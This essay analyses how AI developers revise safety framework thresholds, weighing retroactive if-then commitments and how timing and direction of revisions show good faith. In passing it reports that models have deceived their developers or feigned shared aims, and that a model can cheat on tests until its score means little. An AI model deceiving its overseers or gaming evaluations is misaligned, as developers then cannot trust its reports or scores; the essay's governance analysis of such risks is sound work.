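On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that this came just as OpenAI's models approached or reached the critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic had already replaced its original promise to pause and changed its definition of the higher biology threshold.

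Some thresholds have been removed. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, including a Critical level for models that could convince almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unconvincing. He also gave them to o3, an OpenAI model, whose response recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research.

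Retroactive if-then commitments are a proposed remedy for this. Developers would ask what they would have promised a few years ago, before they had products to protect, then act as if they had promised it. A sensible person in 2020 might have said that companies should pause if an AI deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so under this proposal developers should already have paused. They would resume only after safety researchers agreed on remedies and developers put them in place. Developers would also pause when it is debatable whether a model has reached a milestone, because the commitment is meant to cover systems that look potentially dangerous.

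The idea is useful for checking one's own reasoning. Someone who finds a result tolerable in 2026 can ask whether they would have found it tolerable in 2020. If not, they need a better explanation for the change than having got used to it.

It has a serious flaw as a rule for companies, because nobody made these promises and so everyone can invent the ones that suit them. A critic can claim that any deception was supposed to mean a pause, while a company can claim that only successful deception with serious consequences was. People in 2020 might also have chosen a milestone that later turned out to be harmless, as earlier generations might have done with chess.

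Real documents from the past are a firmer standard, and judging a company by them doesn't always show that it broke its rules. OpenAI's 2023 limit of "medium" risk applied after safeguards, so although Astra's release looks like a breach, a fair comparison would have to score Astra under the old rules with its new protections in place. OpenAI could publish that assessment whenever it replaces a framework, by applying the old rules to its current models and showing where the results differ.

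### When revising a threshold is reasonable

The thresholds set in 2023 were unlikely to be exactly right, because they were guesses about systems that did not yet exist. Since then, researchers have found that models which write excellent laboratory protocols may give novices little help in the lab, that a model can cheat on a test so often that its score means little, and that a model can be dangerous inside a company before it is released. A company that ignored these findings to keep its original wording would keep its promise without protecting anyone. A threshold that is too low also does harm by causing false alarms.

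Some revisions have made the rules stricter, such as OpenAI's wider monitoring and Anthropic's risk reports and outside review. But both companies have moved away from rules that would make them stop and towards rules that make them protect, monitor and disclose. This may be the right lesson from experience, but commercial pressure alone would also lead a company to make the same change.

Timing helps to tell these apart. A revision is easier to trust if the company makes it before knowing how its next model will score, gives a reason that would apply equally to a rival's model, and keeps the old rule in force until the new one is ready. Approval by someone who doesn't profit from the release would also help.

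The direction of a company's revisions is also evidence. If its original thresholds were honest best guesses, new information should lead the company to tighten them about as often as loosen them, and the chance that five revisions in a row would all loosen them is about 3% (0.5⁵). A run of loosening is weaker evidence if the company deliberately set its thresholds low to get an early warning, because it would expect to raise some of them later. But a company that already expects to loosen a rule when a model gets close to the threshold should loosen it now, and defend the change before anyone knows which product will benefit.
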